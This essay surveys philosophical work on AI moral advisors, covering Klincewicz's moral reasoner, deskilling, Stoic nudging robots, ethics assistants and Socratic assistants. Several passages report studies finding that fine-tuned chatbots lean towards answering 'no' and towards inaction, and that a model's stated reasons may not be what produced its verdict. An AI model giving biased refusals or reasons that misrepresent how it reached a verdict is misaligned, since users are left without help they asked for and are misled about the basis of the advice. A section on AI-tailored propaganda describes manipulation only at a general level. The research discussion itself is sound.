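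This weakens the case for the moral reasoner, whose main advantage over value-based advice was supposed to be its reasons, but it isn't decisive. Participants read a few sentences about a small matter and could not argue back, while Klincewicz imagined a program that would keep giving John reasons after he had ignored its first suggestion. Landes and colleagues also cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with no significant decline in the effect after two months. Those beliefs were stubborn, like John's, but they were about facts, so the result is more relevant to false things John believes about Chinese people than to his view of who deserves justice.

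### Building a program that reasons

In 2016 Klincewicz wrote that engineering such a system faced "formidable technical and theoretical obstacles" and would need a massive amount of research that might never happen. In *Challenges to engineering moral reasoners* (2017), a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, he turned to the problems of time and context. In John's case, a program that compares consequences would have to decide how far ahead to look, since a report that protects people next year might expose the victim to retaliation next week. It would also have to recognise which details matter, such as whether John can report the officer anonymously.

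In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz observe that it is unclear what it would mean to build an AI that makes moral judgements. They argue that such projects should draw on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true.

Language models have removed the obstacle of having to turn Kant's theory into code, since they can write a Kantian or utilitarian argument about almost any situation in seconds. But someone still has to decide which theory should prevail when the theories disagree. Richter criticises Klincewicz for assuming that moral behaviour is easy to tell from immoral behaviour, when people usually turn to ethics because the answer is unclear. This objection hardly affects the case of John, where Kantians and utilitarians would agree, but it does affect the promise of a definite yes or no in harder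 cases, such as assisted suicide.

A chatbot may also lean towards one moral theory without telling its users. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Klincewicz wanted engineers to choose a theory for a non-arbitrary reason, but this shift may have been a side effect of training.

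A language model's definite answers can also be biased, as Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder documented in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). They first gave 22 dilemmas to four language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing. In two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

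404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for both biases. When helping others required a change, such as quitting a job, the models and people both chose to help about half the time. When helping required only carrying on as before, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time, and people still did so about half the time. In everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum, switching between "doing X" and "not doing X" in the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's answers.

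This matters for John because his failure was an omission. If he asked whether he should report the officer, both biases would favour "no". If he asked whether he should keep silent, one would favour "yes" and the other "no". A model might well give the right answer anyway, since his case is less evenly balanced than the dilemmas in these studies, and companies have since replaced the models that Cheung and colleagues tested. But if an adviser's verdict depends on how the question is worded, the reasons it gives are not the ones that produced the verdict, and Klincewicz's whole case for the reasoner is that users could respond to its reasons.

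The biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that, in the final study, the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed both biases and the version without that training did not. Maier told Dolan that the research had not tested whether the biased advice sways anyone. Wolff's results and those of Landes and colleagues suggest that it could, because their participants followed advice in either direction as long as it looked reasonable.

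### The same techniques as propaganda

By 2025 Klincewicz was treating machine persuasion as a threat. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) define slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They point out that, unlike a newspaper, generative AI can tailor a message to one person's location, habits and personality, and can produce messages faster and in far greater quantity than human writers. Repetition also makes the content more persuasive, because people tend to believe statements they have encountered before. Corrections only partly undo the damage, since false information keeps influencing people's reasoning after they learn it is false.

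Some of these methods resemble the ones Klincewicz had recommended for John. The moral reasoner might also tailor its arguments to the individual, and it would also benefit from unearned trust. Klincewicz and colleagues describe how Sinclair, an American media company, made presenters at its local stations read an identical script, which presumably benefited from viewers' trust in their neighbourhood reporters. They also cite a *Guardian* report that News Corp Australia was publishing 3,000 AI-generated "local" stories a week. They stress that propaganda need not be false, because it can work by directing attention to selected truths. This is close to Tsai's example of someone who presents only part of the evidence, and it means a program could manipulate people without telling them anything untrue.

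Better intentions would not be enough to distinguish the moral reasoner from a propagandist, since many propagandists believe in their cause. A program that can argue for anything is also useful to people who want an excuse. Klincewicz and colleagues note that officials who authorise atrocities need propaganda only to give them a plausible justification, not to convince them. John could likewise ask a chatbot for reasons to stay out of police business. GPT-4o readily argued for breaking a promise to an uncle when Landes and colleagues asked it to.

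It is less clear how much of this is already happening. Several of the examples in *Slopaganda* predate generative AI, and the paper says that the fake images and audio from the 2024 American presidential campaign don't meet its definition because they were one-off posts. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make or combat AI-generated propaganda in Taiwan and India, and found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. AI helped them mostly by making it easier to communicate across languages and media, and to evade detection. Such openness meets one condition of honest persuasion, but an openly artificial message can still play on fear or leave out half the evidence.

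*Slopaganda* proposes remedies that include warning people about misleading messages before they see them, games in which players act as fake-news producers, and keeping a third-person diary for a month to increase intellectual humility. Klincewicz and colleagues even suggest using propagandists' targeting methods to send counter-messages to people whose personalities make them prone to conspiracy theories. But they say that technological measures should be transparent and should help "those who want to overcome their own prejudices". That condition rules out exploiting undeserved trust, but it also excludes John, who doesn't want to overcome his prejudices.

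## Would AI moral advice weaken people's own judgement?

An honest program that gives good advice could still leave its users worse at making moral decisions. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through lack of practice when a technology takes over their exercise. Her argument, which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply to AI advice, runs roughly as follows:

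1. People acquire moral skill through practice, which takes suitable conditions and enough repetition.
2. No formula settles every case, so even a committed Kantian or utilitarian has to interpret each situation and notice what matters in it.
3. People who let a machine do this get less practice.
4. Without practice, their judgement weakens, and so does their motivation to use it.
5. Moral skills are valuable in themselves, unlike map-reading, so getting better at something else does not make up for losing them.

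Whether a machine reduces people's practice at moral judgement depends on what they would have done without it. A shopper who used to choose eggs by the picture on the box loses no practice when an app checks the farm for her, but a manager who used to think hard about whether to dismiss someone loses some if he now asks a chatbot.

### Evidence from other skills

Whether less practice leads to less ability is an empirical question. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot as evidence that people who constantly rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. But they also mention a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. The results may differ because drivers follow the directions, while Go players study the machine's moves and then have to play their own games.

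Neither result shows what would happen to moral judgement. A driver soon notices a wrong turn, and a researcher can check the route against a map. People whose moral judgement has declined may never notice, and to measure the decline, a researcher would first need a standard of good judgement that others accept. People also make moral decisions all day, with their families and at work, so if an app advised them only on shopping, they would still get most of their usual practice.

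A direct test would give people AI advice for several months, take it away, and compare their judgement with that of people who never had it. The experiments by Wolff and by Landes, Francis and Everett don't test this, because they measured what people decided with the advice in front of them. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, a plan for research on moral automation, argues that the technology is too new and too powerful for anyone to wait for a long-term study. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, say that nobody should release such technology for moral decisions until there is good evidence that it does not deskill people. People already ask general-purpose chatbots for moral guidance, so that condition comes too late for much of the advice they get.

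The concern at ANU also extends beyond advice. Personal AI may soon choose between its owner's conflicting commitments, and robots may take over duties of care that people now perform for each other. Either change could leave people with less moral practice, even if they never ask a machine a moral question.

### Robots that prompt Stoic exercises

One response is to build machines that give people more practice. In *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, Klincewicz (2019) proposed robots that would nudge people towards the contemplative exercises of the ancient Stoics. A nudge is an intervention that steers a choice while leaving the person free to choose otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose definition Klincewicz largely follows, gives satellite navigation as an example. Satellite navigation is also a common example of deskilling, which suggests that a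 nudge can weaken an ability even when it leaves people free to choose.

Unlike a navigation system, Klincewicz's nudges are meant to make people think. A robot might ask someone about their choices, values and life to make them more inclined to see things from other people's perspectives. Ancient Stoicism offers plenty of material for such prompts. Seneca described going over his day every night and asking himself which of his faults he had resisted. Hierocles pictured a person's relationships as circles, with close family near the centre and all of humanity at the edge, and advised drawing the outer circles inwards. A robot could ask Seneca's question at bedtime, or ask its owner to think of a stranger in the news as a cousin.

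The idea of a robot that improves people morally came from Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin, who imagined one that smiles when children share their toys and looks disappointed when they refuse. They drew on Rawls's theory of justice, and in a later paper they turned to encouraging empathy and charity. Klincewicz objects that a dislike of inequality fits many ethical theories besides Rawls's, and that empathy is a biased guide. He would rather train what he calls capacities, the psychological mechanisms that let people have moral beliefs at all, as he and his co-authors had proposed in *Drugs and Hugs*. Designers would then not have to wait for philosophers to agree on which beliefs are correct.

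This avoids a problem with the moral reasoner, which had to argue from particular ethical theories. The robots still aren't neutral, because, as Klincewicz admits, anyone who selects a capacity as morally important is already making assumptions about morality. He wants the exercises to help people extend their concern to others and avoid parochialism, but someone who thinks loyalty to family and country comes first might see this as a change for the worse.

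All of these nudges could run on a phone, but Klincewicz prefers a robot with a roughly human shape because a smile or a nod can affect people's emotions directly. He cites research in which the robot resembled a person with authority as evidence that robots can influence people in morally relevant settings. But a robot that influences people by looking authoritative seems poorly suited to strengthening their own judgement.

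His evidence for the exercises themselves is indirect. It comes from cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), in which patients learn to examine and change unhelpful patterns of thought, and whose founders acknowledged a debt to the Stoics. Reviews consistently find that CBT helps with conditions such as anxiety and depression. Klincewicz infers that Stoic practices may also change moral behaviour, as the Stoics intended. This is a large inference, because someone who learns to question anxious thoughts may feel much better without treating anyone else better. CBT patients have also usually asked for help with something that makes them suffer, while people who lack concern for strangers rarely suffer from it themselves.

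Klincewicz sets out to answer the objection that there are cheaper and more effective ways to encourage moral development. He replies that robots offer possibilities nothing else does, which at least partly justifies the expense. He does not address deskilling, but his design suggests an answer to it, because the robot asks the question and the person has to do the thinking. The design would succeed if the person went on asking the question after the robot had gone. Someone who reflects only when a robot tells them to is no longer noticing for themselves when reflection is needed, which is one of the skills Vallor had in mind.

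### Flora's lunch

By 2022 Klincewicz was writing explicitly about deskilling. His chapter with O'Neill and Kemmer examines the artificial ethics assistant (AEA), an AI system designed and used to improve a person's moral thinking. Its main example is Flora, who is discussing climate change and animal welfare with friends in a restaurant when the waiter asks for her order. She can have local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon or vegan quinoa. Flora cares about animals and the environment, but she doesn't know whether fish feel pain or which dish took the most resources to produce. An AEA could tell her, and O'Neill and colleagues ask whether she would have reason to use one.

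They see three main problems, the first of which is privacy. To give Flora personal advice, an AEA would need a detailed record of her values, past choices and regrets. A lunch order reveals little by itself, but a system that could advise her on most of her life would hold some of the most sensitive information about her. Others would want to see it. A landlord might want to know whether a prospective tenant respects property, or a man whether his fiancée secretly thinks occasional cheating is acceptable. Until now, people have learned about each other's values only piecemeal, through what others say and do. O'Neill and colleagues add that the data could expose people who never used an AEA, because patterns found among users would allow predictions about similar people.

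Other people will always influence the advice. Flora can enter her values, but she doesn't design the system, and even the order in which it lists the four dishes might affect what she picks. A company with an interest in what she eats would have an incentive to steer her. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users could ever adequately confirm that an AEA was following their values and not somebody else's. This weakens the case for Savulescu's value-based advisors, which rests on the user being in charge. The system might also change Flora's values without anyone intending it, or keep them from developing as they would if she thought things through without it.

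The remaining problem, advice without adequate reasons, is the closest to deskilling. Suppose Flora visits her grandmother, who has cooked a chicken for her. By Flora's own values, the best thing to do is to eat it. She does, but only because the AEA advises it. She hasn't recognised that her grandmother went to some trouble or that refusing might hurt her. O'Neill and colleagues cite the philosopher Philip Nickel, who argues that acting morally requires understanding what morality demands and why. On his view, Flora's action may not be a moral one. She is also no better prepared to decide for herself in a similar situation.

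The chapter links this problem to machine learning systems whose workings are too complex for anyone to understand. It was published shortly before chatbots that offer reasons for almost anything came into wide use. A chatbot's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but Flora can still assess them herself. If it mentions her grandmother's effort, she can see that the effort was real and counts for something. She then has an adequate reason, however the chatbot reached its answer. O'Neill and colleagues agree that a user who acquires good reasons this way no longer depends on the advice itself.

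They also raise a worry that would remain even if the advisor gave good reasons. Flora may have a duty to think of her grandmother's feelings spontaneously. If so, even a perfectly reliable reminder from a computer would leave something missing, just as a birthday message means less if an assistant remembered the date.

### Before the decision or during it

O'Neill and colleagues distinguish help given before a person faces a moral question from help given while they are deciding. Preparatory help includes training in recognising what others feel, practice on cases the person is likely to meet at work, and the Stoic exercises from Klincewicz's 2019 paper. It also includes finding patterns in someone's past judgements to show them which principles they have been following. On-the-spot help includes screening the menu for meat, reminding Flora of her grandmother's feelings, or recommending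 a dish.

They think preparatory help is less likely to deskill people because it is meant to leave them with skills and information they can use later. If Flora has spent an evening working through arguments about eating animals, she can draw on them at the next restaurant without her phone. If an app screens the menu for her, she'll need the app again next time. This argument is based on the purpose of the help, not on evidence of its effects, but it does explain why a driving instructor and a chauffeur affect someone's driving differently.

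However, the timing of advice is only a rough guide to whether it weakens judgement. The monitor in Savulescu and Maslen's moral AI gives its warnings on the spot, but users who learn from the warnings to recognise when they are thinking badly could eventually do without it. A program that gave Flora a list of approved dishes in advance would prepare her only to obey the list. Users protect a skill by exercising it, and they have more time to do so during an evening at home than when a waiter is waiting for their order.

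The chapter's aim is also narrower than Klincewicz's was in 2016. He hoped then to change the minds of users like John, whereas O'Neill and colleagues leave such people aside and deal mainly with those who, like Flora, are unsure what their own values require in a particular case. An AEA could still offer arguments about core values, starting from premises the user already accepts or probably would accept on reflection. The chapter therefore doesn't retract the 2016 proposal, but its warnings apply to that proposal at least as strongly. A moral reasoner would also have designers whose influence its users couldn't trace, and John would learn little by obeying it. O'Neill and colleagues call the three problems they raise "rather serious obstacles" even to their more modest project.

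### What it takes to have a moral ability

The deskilling argument depends on the assumption that an ability belongs to a person and that a machine can take it away. Klincewicz (2025) discusses a debate about know-how that bears on this assumption. His paper, *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities*, is a reply to Gloria Andrada and Adam Carter's *Mind-Technology Problems for Know-How Anti-Intellectualism*. Their article is about anti-intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something consists in being able to do it intentionally. Intellectualists hold that it consists in knowing some fact.

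Andrada and Carter work within a framework called the Mind-Technology Problem. One of its originators, Klaus Gärtner, writes in a notice from SERRC (2025), the journal that published Klincewicz's reply, that smart technology and generative AI require people to rethink what minds are. Klincewicz sets the framework aside and focuses on what their article contributes to the debate about technologies meant to improve people morally. He credits it with listing general questions about any ability and the technology connected with it: how the two are related, how that relationship bears on knowledge, and how to evaluate it. He also finds that the article implicitly raises the question of how social and cultural context affects abilities that depend on technology, and he welcomes how it applies an abstract dispute about know-how to current questions in the philosophy of technology.

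If knowing how to treat her grandmother well consists in knowing facts, an AEA could in principle give Flora that knowledge by telling her the right ones. If it consists in an ability, as anti-intellectualists hold, being told is not enough, and the preference for training over advice looks well founded. But anti-intellectualism also allows that Flora and her AEA might together have an ability that Flora alone lacks, as a short-sighted person can read road signs with glasses on. People don't say that glasses deskill their wearers, so anyone who says that an AEA deskills its users has to explain why moral abilities should work without equipment. Vallor's claim that these abilities are part of good character is one attempt to do so.

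### Questions instead of verdicts

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai offer another explanation, which distinguishes two ways of learning from someone else. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she has deferred to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she has found out for herself, which they call inspiration. Deference is often harmless, and it is the only way most people can learn who the last Byzantine emperor was. But they argue that deference in moral matters gives people conclusions without the understanding they would need for a new case.

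Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore contrast "authority machines", which issue advice for users to follow, with "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds. An authority machine would tell Flora to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask her why someone would choose the pizza. They count the value-based advisors proposed by Savulescu and his co-authors as authority machines if the advisors give no reasons, even though users supply the values.

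Of the existing designs, they favour the Socratic assistant proposed by the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. Its users first say what they think they should do. The program then questions them about the facts they rely on, the meaning of their words and the logic of their argument, and leaves the decision to them. Lara and Deckers object that users of value-based advisors needn't understand how the advice follows from their values, and so might have gained little if the machine stopped working.

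Klincewicz groups the Socratic assistant with his own moral reasoner because both rely on dialogue and argument, but they differ in who has to produce the answer. The reasoner reaches a verdict and defends it, so John can listen to the whole case and contribute nothing. The Socratic assistant can't proceed until its user has said something, which guarantees some practice. But it may never tell John he is wrong. Even without a verdict of its own, it must choose which of his assumptions to question, and that choice gives its designers much of the influence that O'Neill and colleagues worry about.

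Lara and Deckers describe a procedure, while Landes, Voinea and Uszkai are more concerned with the user's attitude. They point out that "are you sure you want to order steak?" is phrased as a question but works as an instruction, while a flat assertion can prompt thought in someone who treats it as a claim to examine. In one of their examples, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper, and one day this leads her to find a real mistake. Similarly, an AI system doesn't have to understand morality to prompt a useful thought.

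This makes inspiration hard to engineer, because designers control the program's output but not how people take it. Users must take the machine seriously enough to think about its questions, but not so seriously that they look for the approved answer. In experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, participants followed advice without reasons about as readily as advice with plausible ones, which suggests that people lean towards deferring. Thinking is also tiring, and being caught in an inconsistency is unpleasant, so with a waiter standing beside her, Flora might well prefer the machine that just names a dish.

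The Socratic assistant also trains something different from what Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want from it. They define moral enhancement as an improvement in motivation, the disposition to do what one ought to do for its own sake, but questions about facts and logic train reasoning. Flora might conclude after an excellent dialogue that she should be a vegetarian and then order the roast beef because it smells delicious. Understanding why something is wrong may well strengthen the motive to avoid it, but Persson and Savulescu doubted this link when they argued that education was not enough.

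The interviewee in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People*, discussing a Socratic assistant, accepts that people might come to depend on AI and defer to it in ethical decisions, and would be more protective of children because they are still developing. Klincewicz, by contrast, suggested that robots could complement the moral education children get at home or at school. A child who has always had a machine to ask the questions might never learn to ask them, whereas an adult who loses that skill by relying too heavily on a machine can perhaps recover it.
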